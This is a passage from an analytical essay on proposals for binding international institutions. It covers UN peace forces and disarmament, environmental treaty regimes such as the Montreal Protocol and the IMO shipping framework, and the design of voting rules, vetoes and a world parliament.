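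The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was given the job of inspecting nuclear facilities but not ownership of them. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, and in 1993 the agency took the matter to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

### General disarmament and a world police force

Grenville Clark was a New York lawyer who had advised Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. In 1944 Stimson told him to go home and work out how to stop the next war and all those after it. Clark spent much of his remaining life on the problem. In 1958 he and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, published *World Peace Through World Law*, which set out a revised UN Charter article by article.

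Clark and Sohn thought that a world authority could not police heavily armed states, so they proposed disarming every state. After two years spent setting up inspection and counting weapons, each country would cut its forces by a tenth each year for ten years. States would then have only lightly armed police to keep order at home, and a United Nations Peace Force would take over responsibility for stopping aggression.

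Clark and Sohn's Peace Force would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. To prevent any country from capturing it, they capped each country's share of the troops at 3 percent and placed the bases outside the largest states. A committee of five officers from smaller countries would command the force, under civilians answerable to a General Assembly with votes weighted by population. The force would normally have no nuclear weapons, but the Assembly could release some from a UN stockpile if a state used nuclear weapons or was about to.

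The superpowers briefly endorsed something similar. In September 1961 the American and Soviet negotiators John McCloy and Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for general disarmament in stages, with a UN peace force at the end. They could not agree on what inspectors would be allowed to see. The Americans wanted to check the weapons each side still had, while the Soviet government would allow checks only on weapons it destroyed and argued that anything more would be legalised espionage. Both positions made sense, because counting destroyed missiles would not reveal hidden ones, but a full count of the remaining missiles could give an enemy a list of targets.

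Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff have updated Clark and Sohn's plan. Their International Peace Force would have 600,000 to 1.2 million full-time volunteers and up to 2.4 million in reserve. Their plan would leave states only the weapons they need for internal security. Members of the force would declare loyalty to the UN, and no country could supply more than 5 percent of them. Units of more than a hundred people would have to mix nationalities. The UN would own the arms factories and spread bases and weapons over eleven to twenty regions. The force could not have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

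A reformed General Assembly would authorise action, or allow a 24-member Executive Council without vetoes to do so. A military committee would direct the operation under the Council's control. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would also adopt Clark and Sohn's revision of Article 42, which now says that the Security Council "may" use force if sanctions are inadequate. The revision says that the Assembly or Executive Council "shall" use it. The change is meant to prevent inaction like that during the Rwandan genocide, but it would also oblige the body to fight when fighting might be reckless.

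They estimate that 800,000 full-time troops would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person in the world, compared with the $234 per person that states were spending on their militaries. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, an earlier version of their plan, put the cost of a force of that size at $70 billion. Even the higher figure looks low, because it comes to about $190,000 per soldier, when the United States was spending roughly $500,000 for each of its active troops in 2018. Members that already fall behind on their peacekeeping dues would have to reliably pay far more.

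Other reformers have asked for much less. Secretary-General Trygve Lie proposed a guard of 5,000 in 1948, mainly to supervise truces and referendums, but had to reduce it to 800 after the Soviet Union objected and the Western powers showed little enthusiasm. Johnstone proposes a standing service of 2,400 people to protect civilians. There is some precedent for small forces. In December 1934 the League sent 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to keep order during a referendum in the Saar, a territory it had administered since the First World War. The soldiers never had to use their weapons, but Germany had accepted the vote and expected to win it.

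### Coercing a great power

All of these plans face the problem that nobody can coerce a nuclear-armed great power without risking the war that the institution exists to prevent. The veto, which is often blamed for this, is partly a symptom of it. Johnstone observes that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies could lawfully have fought for Ukraine without the Council's permission, because Article 51 of the Charter allows states to defend one another. They sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send their armies, largely because they feared a nuclear war, a fear that abolishing the veto would not have removed.

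Supporters of a world force reply that a sufficiently strong force would rarely have to fight. Lopez-Claros and colleagues compare it to a $6 billion fund that helped Poland defend its currency in the early 1990s, which deterred speculators so well that Poland never used it. But a state with nuclear missiles could destroy the force's bases, whereas speculators could not retaliate against the fund. To threaten such a state credibly, the force would need nuclear weapons of its own, which would make it a nuclear power.

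Clark and Sohn give a better reply, which is that states should disarm first so that the force never faces a great power's army. That would work if disarmament were complete and everyone could verify it. However, hidden weapons become more valuable as other states disarm. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each and one of them conceals 20. Those 20 make almost no difference at the start, but if both sides declare that they have reached zero, the state that hid them has a monopoly. In the model, G rises with each stage of disarmament, so detection has to improve just to keep deterrence at the same level.

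Even perfect inspection would not end the danger of war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, and that a crisis could start a race to rearm. Peace would then depend on whether a head start gave a large advantage. Countries with large industries would also remain more powerful than the others.

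### War returning as civil war

Another objection is that a world authority would turn wars between states into civil wars. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that groups would fight to control such an authority or to escape from it. The philosopher John Rawls, following Immanuel Kant, expected a world government to become either a despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A common government has not guaranteed peace within countries. Of the 49 active armed conflicts that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted in 2016, 47 were within states.

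That count does not show that a government makes war more likely, because most countries were not having civil wars, and those that were often had weak or hated governments. But this does little to help the case for a world authority, which would begin with hardly any shared loyalty, least of all among people whose country had just lost a world war.

The plans for a peace force include some safeguards against a break-up. A rebelling country could not recall a large national contingent, because its citizens would make up no more than 5 percent of the troops and would serve in mixed units. A rebel movement that seized all the UN bases in one region would get at most a tenth of the weapons. If national disarmament had worked, the rebels would also lack bombers and nuclear missiles, so a civil war might kill far fewer people than a world war. These safeguards are weakest when several large countries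 rebel together and still have the factories to rearm.

The objection also depends on what the authority does. People would have more reason to fight over a government that controlled taxes, migration and schools than over an agency that only inspected and removed heavy weapons. Limiting the authority's powers would make secession less attractive, though even a narrow agency would need a way to make states fund it.

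### The danger of getting there

In 1756, Jean-Jacques Rousseau questioned how the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation could be put into effect. The federation would fight any member who defied it. Rousseau thought it would last if it ever existed, because rulers would see how much they gained. But he did not believe they would create it voluntarily, and a revolution to impose it might do "more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

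The period before a new body has proved itself is dangerous. A government that gives up its army must trust a force that has never fought, and a government that expects its rivals to gain from the change may prefer to attack while it still can. The dispute over the Baruch Plan was largely about this period. The Soviet government would not accept controls until the Americans disarmed, which they refused to do before the controls worked.

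Proportional cuts are meant to keep the military balance steady during disarmament. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would have all countries disarm at the same time after a two-year preparation, as in Clark and Sohn's timetable. During the transition, each country would make a tenth of its forces available to the UN, with a quarter of the combined total ready for immediate action. Disarming simultaneously addresses the fear of disarming alone, but the same percentage cut affects countries differently. A country with hostile neighbours on three sides may be unable to defend its borders after a 50 percent cut, while an island may be as safe as before.

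Great powers may also refuse to take part. Lopez-Claros and colleagues (2020), in *Some Immediate Steps Forward*, suggest that if a permanent member blocked the revised Charter, most governments could found a new organisation without that member and later fold the UN into it. They point out that states created the International Criminal Court and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons without initial agreement from all the great powers. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A peace force that excluded Russia, China or the United States would look to the excluded country much like a hostile alliance.

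A catastrophe could destroy the capacity that a new institution needs, so waiting for one would not make the transition easy either. Disarmament would be especially hard, because inspectors would have to find weapons in countries whose records had burned and whose armies had split up. Some commanders might decide that the warheads they still held were their only protection.

### Mutual restraint without a world state

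Deudney accepts much of Hobbes's account of the problem but rejects a world state as the solution. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from the violence of both unrestrained rivals and an unrestrained ruler. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and no one rules them all. His main historical example is the early United States, whose member states kept their own militias under a federal government with a small army and divided powers.

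For nuclear weapons, this means arranging forces so that no government can gain much by striking first. States could limit their arsenals, store warheads away from missiles, make launches take longer and admit each other's inspectors. In the model, these steps mainly reduce G. If they cut G from 10 to 4 and S stays at 50, a 9 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter. The usual punishment for cheating is that the other side ends its own restraint, which requires no vote or world army.

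The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, shows that rivals can agree to give up some weapons and accept inspection. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. Each government could see the other giving up weapons as it gave up its own, which the stages of the Baruch Plan had never offered the Soviet side. The treaty is the most successful precedent discussed here, although it covered only one class of weapon and left both countries with thousands of warheads.

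Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the parties want it. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Deudney's early American example is also mixed, since the union fell into a civil war in 1861 that killed more than 600,000 people and left it with a much stronger central government. His approach avoids the most dangerous parts of the transition because no state has to surrender its means of defence to an untested force. However, a state that stops cooperating faces only the resistance that other states choose to offer.

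## Bodies meant to manage environmental damage

Environmental damage is mostly a by-product of ordinary work. A government can end an invasion by recalling its army, but it cannot stop pollution as easily, because millions of people depend on the power stations, farms, lorries and ships that cause it. Troops could close a coal-fired power station but not replace the electricity it supplied.

The harm also builds up gradually. Missing a pollution target by 5 percent is less obviously an attack on other countries than an invasion is. Scientists have to work out how much pollution is too much, and their estimates change. Countries then have to run their economies differently for decades to comply. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now requires most rich countries to cut their production of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, to 60 percent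 of a baseline from 2024 and to 15 percent from 2036. Every government that takes office in between has to keep to the timetable.

### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose ten countries share an atmosphere. Cutting pollution costs a country 3 units and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts pollution alone loses 2. If all ten do it, each gets a benefit of 10 and ends up 7 better off.

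But a country that leaves the work to the other nine gains 9 and pays nothing, which economists call free riding. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2 if it does not cut. Reassurance can remove much of a state's motive for attacking a neighbour, but it does not help here, because a country that fully trusts the others to cut still gains by not cutting.

Smaller groups can make some progress. If four countries cut together, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each ends up 1 better off, while the six outsiders each gain 4 without cutting. Any of the four would do better by leaving.

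A binding vote can solve this problem. If the ten agree in advance that a majority can order everyone to cut, each gives up the chance of 9 in return for a dependable 7. This assumes that countries obey the order and that cutting has the same benefits and drawbacks for each of them, though in reality these differ between countries.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to letting a majority of the world's states set environmental policy for the rest. In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that some man-made chemicals, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. About two dozen governments agreed in the 1987 protocol to use less of them, and every UN member has since joined.

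Article 2(9) lets the parties adopt "adjustments", which tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and no party can opt out. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

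The original voting rule favoured the biggest users. Under the 1987 text, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few rich countries could together block a change. In 1990 the parties replaced this test with the separate majorities.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never outvoted anyone. The possibility of a vote may make reluctant governments more willing to settle, though this is hard to prove. The rule doesn't cover adding a new chemical, which takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. A party can also leave the Protocol on a year's notice.

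Leaving would be expensive, however, because a country that left would lose suppliers and customers for the controlled chemicals. Article 4 requires parties to ban trade in these chemicals with states outside the treaty, unless they find that an outsider is complying anyway.

Article 5 of the Protocol allowed developing countries to delay the original cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. The treaty acknowledges that these countries' compliance will depend on money and technology from richer parties. If that help is inadequate, a developing country can report that it cannot comply, and the parties may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

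Russia became a test of this mixture of pressure and help. In 1995 it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied aid to a timetable. Donor governments then paid, through the World Bank, to close its CFC factories, and production stopped in 2000.

Detection can also be easier than in arms control. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties had phased out by 2010, were rising again. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, without inspecting any factories. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

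Ozone was an unusually favourable case, though. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that, by the US government's estimates, the United States would have gained from the cuts even if it had acted alone. This is the position of a country in the ten-country example whose cuts cost it less than 1. Few countries are in that position with fossil fuels.

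Few treaties have copied the adjustment rule. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of 691 environmental agreements, found that treaties have become easier to change, but generally in ways that let states avoid changes they have not accepted, so members of the same treaty can end up with different obligations. The legal scholar Krisch (2013) similarly found that global problems had put only limited pressure on the requirement that states consent to treaties, and that governments had turned more to informal rules and small groups.

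### Shipping and the Net-Zero Framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) can make rules for nearly all of the world's merchant ships. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt amendments to the technical annexes of MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution. An amendment then takes effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

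A party that objects alone is not bound, so the rule is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's. But the objecting party's ships still have to meet the new standard in the ports of states that accept it. The IMO used this procedure to cut the permitted sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent in 2020.

The Net-Zero Framework would use the same procedure to limit greenhouse gases. It would set two targets for a large ship's emissions per unit of energy, and tighten both over time. Under the 2025 draft, a ship would at first pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would reward cleaner ships, pay for new fuels and help developing countries, according to WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026).

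In April 2025, 63 states backed the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework. By the time the IMO met in October to adopt it, the United States had threatened the draft's supporters with tariffs, port charges and visa restrictions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reported that delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Adoption would have needed a two-thirds majority, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta were threatening to break with the EU's common position.

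Even if the vote had succeeded, its result might not have lasted. Liberia, an opponent, has one of the world's largest shipping registers. Together with Panama and the Marshall Islands, it accounts for more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage. The tonnage test gives great influence to countries that register ships, even if they own few of them.

Talks resumed in the spring of 2026. The United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers argued that any measure needed consensus and should not be punitive, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The draft survived, but on December 4 governments postponed the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries for the delay and noted that most governments had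 supported the two targets and the fund.

The next date for adoption is October 2027. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reported that governments may instead choose a weaker version, with a slower start and less money for vulnerable countries, but they would have to approve its text in April. Saudi Arabia wants to let shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Each delay matters because large ships last about 25 years.

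The United States has no veto at the IMO, but it did not need one in 2025 because it could threaten individual governments with tariffs. Each of the hundred or so governments voting knew that its own vote would probably not decide the result, while an American tariff would fall on it alone. Even a government that wanted the framework to pass was therefore tempted to give way.

### The High Seas Treaty

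The High Seas Treaty took effect on January 17, 2026. It covers the waters and seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, nearly two-thirds of the ocean. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* reported that about 1 percent of these waters were protected.

The treaty's main power is to create protected areas. A government proposes one, and a scientific body assesses it. The conference of the parties then tries to reach consensus. If two-thirds of those voting decide that it cannot, three-quarters can adopt the proposal.

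The negotiators also included an opt-out that lets an outvoted government escape a decision, "reluctantly", according to IDDRI, a French policy institute. A party has 120 days to object and must give one of a few permitted reasons, such as discrimination or a practical inability to comply. It must then, as far as it can, take its own measures with an equivalent effect, and it must renew the objection every three years.

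The conference has little control over fishing, because the treaty forbids it to undermine existing bodies, including the regional organisations that regulate high-seas fishing. Protection in practice will therefore depend partly on whether those organisations vote to put the conference's decisions into effect, as *Implementing the BBNJ Agreement* (Zhang, 2026) explains. States that belong to both will have to bring the conference's decisions to the organisations. For other harmful activities, a state must assess the likely damage, but the same state then decides whether to go ahead.

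The treaty's first conference will meet in New York from January 11 to 22, 2027. The treaty had 104 parties by October. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it will have no vote. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) reported that the treaty's special fund for developing countries was unlikely to be running for at least two years. The parties cannot approve a protected area before their second conference, and they have not decided who would patrol one.

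### Proposals for a stronger authority

On March 11, 1989, twenty-four governments signed a declaration at The Hague calling for a new or stronger UN authority to combat global warming, one that could take effective decisions even without unanimity. France, the Netherlands and Norway had organised the meeting, and Brazil, India and Japan were among the signatories. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not sign.

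The UN climate convention of 1992 created no such body. Its members never agreed on a rule for voting on important matters, so they decide by consensus. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target. The United States left that agreement in January 2026. ABC News reported that the 2026 climate conference, in Turkey, ended in failure.

Others have proposed a world environment organisation. Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa called for one in 1997, and France later campaigned for a similar body. The political scientist Frank Biermann has made the most detailed case. He would turn UNEP, which has little power over governments, into a full UN agency that coordinates the many separate treaties. More ambitious versions would let the organisation decide by majority vote and impose sanctions. Adil Najam, another political scientist, replied that environmental agreements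 fail because governments lack the will to carry them out, and that a new organisation would not change this.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan suggested in 1997 that the UN's Trusteeship Council could look after the global commons, meaning the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The Council had supervised territories on their way to self-government until the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994. But most damage to the atmosphere starts inside countries, where a trustee of the commons would have no authority.

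Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would let their reformed General Assembly pass binding laws on the global environment as well as on peace and security. States could not refuse the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in a dispute.

| Proposal | What it could order | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague Declaration's authority | Measures against global warming, which the International Court of Justice could review | Member states, at times including those that disagreed |
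| Biermann's environment organisation | Regular reports, and consideration of new treaties within a set time | Member governments, which could still refuse to ratify |
| An environment organisation with majority rule and sanctions | Limits on pollution | All members, including those outvoted |
| Annan's trusteeship | Very little, since it would be a forum for governments | Nobody, unless states gave it further powers |
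| Lopez-Claros and colleagues' General Assembly | Environmental laws | All UN members |

### Unequal burdens and development

A majority can easily vote for a policy that harms a few. Suppose one of the ten countries has a cold climate and gains only 0.2 from each country's cut. If all ten act, it gains 2 and pays 3, a net loss of 1, while the others each have a net gain of 7. They would outvote it nine to one.

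The nine have a reasonable case, because the cold country's cut costs it 3 and gives the rest of them 9. They could also afford to pay it a little over 1, which would leave it better off than if nobody had acted. The Hague Declaration promised this kind of compensation to countries with a special burden. A body that could impose cuts but not raise money could not keep such a promise.

The objection from development is harder to answer. Rich countries industrialised by burning coal and oil, and equal percentage cuts would preserve their lead. If one country emits 10 tonnes per person and another emits 2, halving both figures leaves them at 5 and 1, and the poorer country has less room to build roads, houses and power stations. An authority with votes weighted by wealth would probably choose cuts like these.

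China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first for similar reasons. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer parties had agreed to set up a fund. Cutting carbon emissions costs far more than phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2024 governments set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, though many of those countries had sought $1.3 trillion. The record of unpaid UN dues suggests that even the smaller figure is uncertain.

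### Scientific error and democratic consent

An authority that acts on scientific advice will sometimes act on advice that is wrong or incomplete. The IMO's sulphur rule reduced pollution that kills people, but that pollution had also reflected some sunlight back into space, so cleaner fuel slightly increased warming. Under the Montreal Protocol, companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties agreed to cut them.

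These cases are a stronger argument for rules that are easy to revise than for having no rules. The Protocol's parties review the science at least every four years, and the adjustment rule lets them respond without negotiating a new treaty. Delay can also be a mistake, since nobody can bring back an extinct species. Mistakes would be much more dangerous if the body managed the climate directly, for example through automated control of solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight away from the earth.

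A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide shows the difficulty with democratic consent. The Protocol's parties had banned the chemical in rich countries from 2005, except for critical uses. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005 and called on it to take its stocks into account. An environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for permitting more new production than the parties' decisions allowed.

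In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that these decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If they were, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. The ruling did not cover adjustments under Article 2(9), because Congress had included those in its own definition of the Protocol.

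National legislatures can therefore consent in advance to a narrow class of binding changes, and voters know roughly what they have agreed to. Advance consent is much less convincing for an authority over energy, transport and farming. In 2018, protests forced the French government to abandon a fuel tax increase, even though voters could remove that government at the next election. Voters would have far less influence over a world body.

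### Trade and money in place of coercion

Trade measures and finance might make a strong authority unnecessary. In the ten-country example, suppose each member of the agreement restricts trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.3 for each member that does so. An outsider facing six members loses 1.8, less than the 2 it saves by not cutting. With seven members, it loses 2.1 and is better off joining. The agreement then grows without a vote to compel anyone, although the founders must first get seven countries in, and they lose some trade as well.

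Payments can bring in the last members. If nine countries are cutting, the tenth would lose 2 by joining them, but its cut would give the nine a total of 9. They could pay it 3 and still gain 6 between them. But other countries may then hold out for payment too.

The Montreal Protocol supports this argument. South Korea, whose exporters feared losing their markets, joined in 1992, and money helped bring in China and India. The EU is now trying something similar with carbon. It charges for the emissions from making imported steel, cement and several other goods, and deducts any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

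But this is coercion too, and the countries with the largest markets decide how to use it. The EU can press poorer exporters to cut emissions, and the United States could press governments not to support the Net-Zero Framework. Poor countries have little chance of pressing either in return. Voluntary finance has also been weak. A UN biodiversity fund that asks companies to pay for using genetic data had received $6,000 from two companies since February 2025, according to allAfrica.

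Trade measures also depend on a working world economy. After an environmental collapse, countries that had stopped trading would have little to lose by staying outside an agreement.

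## Who votes, who can block, and how the rules can be changed

A body that can bind states needs a rule for deciding when enough of them agree. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock judged such rules by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time members spend bargaining and the concessions they make to win one another's votes, and they rise with the number of members who must agree. External costs are the harm a member suffers from decisions others take against its interest. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero under unanimity, because any member can block a decision.

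Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, so it depends on the subject. A state risks little if a majority can choose the date of a meeting, but a great deal if a majority can send that state's troops to war.

Suppose ten states vote on proposals, and each state independently has a 70 percent chance of favouring any given one. The table shows what happens at each threshold.

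| Votes needed out of ten | Proposals that pass | Proposals that pass over a given state's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 22% |
| 7 | 65% | 14% |
| 8 | 38% | 6% |
| 9 | 15% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |

Real governments can do better than this under a high threshold, because they rewrite proposals until others can accept them. But unanimity gets much harder as a body grows. If each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 99 percent chance of favouring a proposal, there would be only a 14 percent chance that all of them favoured it.

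The political scientist Douglas Rae pointed out that the argument for unanimity overlooks the harm a state can suffer when others block a decision. A rule that lets any large polluter refuse to cut emissions does not protect an island that is losing land to the sea. Andreas Bummel's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* cites an experiment in which groups shared a resource over several generations. The groups almost always exhausted it when each person decided how much to take, but preserved it when they decided by majority vote.

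### Why powerful founders demand a veto

A powerful state has more to fear from being outvoted, because it would supply most of the troops and money. It can also manage better without the institution. According to James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate at the 1945 conference, argued that the United States should keep the right to refuse because it would provide most of the resources. He also told the other delegates that the United States could simply form an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

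In the League of Nations almost every state had a veto, and Japan used its veto to stop the League from condemning its invasion of Manchuria in 1931. The Allied leaders who planned the UN wanted fewer states to have a veto, but each wanted one for his own country. They disagreed mainly about whether a permanent member of the Security Council could vote on a dispute it was involved in. American, British and Chinese officials at first thought it should abstain. The Soviet government refused because it expected little support on the Council and resented its expulsion from the League.

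President Roosevelt, too, worried in January 1945 about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the Americans had no vote. At Yalta in February, the leaders agreed on the compromise now in Article 27, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement.

Both American politicians and the Soviet Union wanted a veto in the UN Charter, and President Truman later wrote that the Senate would have rejected the Charter without one. Justin Haner's *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026) repeats a common view that the United States accepted an absolute veto only because the Soviet Union made it a condition of joining. James shows that this is true mainly of the argument over abstention.

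The smaller states fought hardest over the veto's scope. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted a veto over the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". On June 1 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, insisted that a permanent member could even stop the Council from discussing a dispute. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins took the matter to Stalin, who conceded on June 6.

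The great powers conceded little else. Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would mean having no Charter. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

The number of vetoes could easily have been different. France at first planned to do without a permanent seat, then decided that a veto might keep the Council out of its colonial affairs. Roosevelt had considered a seat for Brazil. James thinks only three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were indispensable. After another catastrophe, the states that could walk away without much loss would probably demand vetoes too, but they might not be the present five.

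A single veto in the UN Security Council can still defeat a large majority. In April 2024 twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted to recommend Palestine for full membership, and only the United States voted against, as The Jakarta Post's *The UN must reform before it loses international trust* (2026) recounts. The General Assembly then backed Palestine by an overwhelming majority, but it cannot admit a new member without the Council's recommendation.

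### Counting states, people and money

The obvious alternative is the Assembly's rule of one vote for each state, which gives small states far more votes per person than large ones. On the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members make up just over two-thirds of the membership but have only about 720 million people, slightly less than 9 percent of humanity. The ten most populous have about 57 percent of humanity and 5 percent of the votes. Bummel thinks this imbalance explains why states will not trust UN bodies to make binding rules.

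Reformers have proposed several other ways to count votes:

- Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, whose disarmament plan depended on a reformed Assembly, gave countries more votes as their populations rose. No country would have more than thirty, and the smallest would have one.
- The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg averaged three figures: a country's share of world population, its share of contributions to the UN budget, and an equal share for each member, which is now 1/193, or about 0.5 percent.
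- Richard Hudson, an American campaigner for world federation, proposed a "binding triad". A decision would need the support of enough states, states with enough of the world's people, and states that pay enough of the budget.
- Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, argued in 1946 that a country's votes should rise with the square root of its population.

Penrose's rule gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, so that citizens of every country have an equal chance of affecting the result. When a country casts its votes as a block, a citizen affects the result only if their vote decides the country's position. If people vote independently and are evenly divided, the chance of this falls with the square root of the population. A citizen of a country with 100 million people is therefore a tenth as likely to decide its position as a citizen of a country with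 one million. To make up for this, the larger country should have ten times as many votes, not a hundred.

The square-root rule depends on people voting independently, which they seldom do, because they follow parties and share the same news. It also does little for people whose governments do not hold free elections. Poland proposed the rule for the European Union in 2007, but the other members rejected it.

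Two hypothetical votes show how much the voting rule matters. In the first, every UN member except the United States, China and India supports a binding limit on a dangerous technology. These three countries have about 39 percent of the world's people and pay about 43 percent of the UN's regular budget. In the second, the 129 least populous members support a proposal and the other 64 oppose it. The table uses 2025 populations and budget shares for 2025 to 2027. The threshold is two-thirds unless otherwise noted.

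| Rule | All but the United States, China and India in favour | Only the 129 least populous in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |
| Security Council, with vetoes | Fails: two permanent members object | Fails: all five object |
| One state, one vote | Passes with 98% | Passes with 67% |
| Clark and Sohn | Passes: the three have at most 90 votes, and the rest at least 190 | Fails |
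| Schwartzberg | Passes with 72% | Fails with under a third |
| Hudson, two-thirds on all three counts | Fails: 61% of people and 57% of the budget | Fails: 9% of people |
| Hudson, two-thirds of states and half of people and budget | Passes | Fails: 9% of people |
| Penrose | Passes with 89% | Fails with 31% |

Hudson's proposal appears twice because its supporters describe it differently. Citizens for Global Solutions, an American group that campaigns for a world federation, asks for two-thirds majorities of states, population and contributions. Bummel describes a version that needs two-thirds of the states but only simple majorities of population and contributions. The first proposal would become law under only one of these versions.

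Neither version gives one state a veto, but the stricter one lets as few as two states block any decision. China and India could do so because they have 35 percent of the world's people, and the United States and China could because they pay 42 percent of the budget. The Montreal Protocol's parties chose a milder rule, requiring separate majorities of developing and other countries.

Counting contributions toward a state's voting weight gives more votes to the states whose money the body needs, but it also favors governments whose people are rich. The drafters must also decide whether to count what a state owes or what it has paid. Bummel would reduce the voting weight of states in arrears.

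Weighted rules have one clear advantage after a catastrophe. If a war or famine changed each country's population and wealth, the weights would change at the next count, whereas a permanent seat stays with the same state. However, somebody would have to do that count, and governments would have a strong motive to exaggerate their populations.

None of these formulas solves the problem of coercing a great power. Under most of them, the first proposal would legally bind three nuclear-armed countries that had all voted against it. A rule that makes it easy to outvote such countries may produce more binding decisions but less compliance.

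### A world parliament

Even if governments' votes are weighted, each government still speaks for everyone in its country, including those who voted against it. Bummel, who runs a group that campaigns for a world parliament, would add a second chamber of individual delegates chosen by voters or national parliaments. The delegates would sit in political groups, each with at least 25 members from three or more world regions.

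Every country would get two seats, normally one for the ruling party and one for the main opposition. These would make up 386 of the 800 seats, and the other 414 would be divided by population. On 2025 figures, India would have about 76 seats, China 74 and the United States 20. Bummel calculates that the ten most populous countries would have 34 percent of the seats and the 128 least populous 36 percent, a compromise between each group's share of the world's population and its share of the world's countries.

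A global law would need the votes of three-quarters or four-fifths of both chambers. It would then take effect unless a quarter of national parliaments objected within nine months. Some laws would apply directly to people and companies, while others would set aims that national parliaments had to write into their own laws. The International Court of Justice could strike down a law that violated human rights or interfered in domestic affairs.

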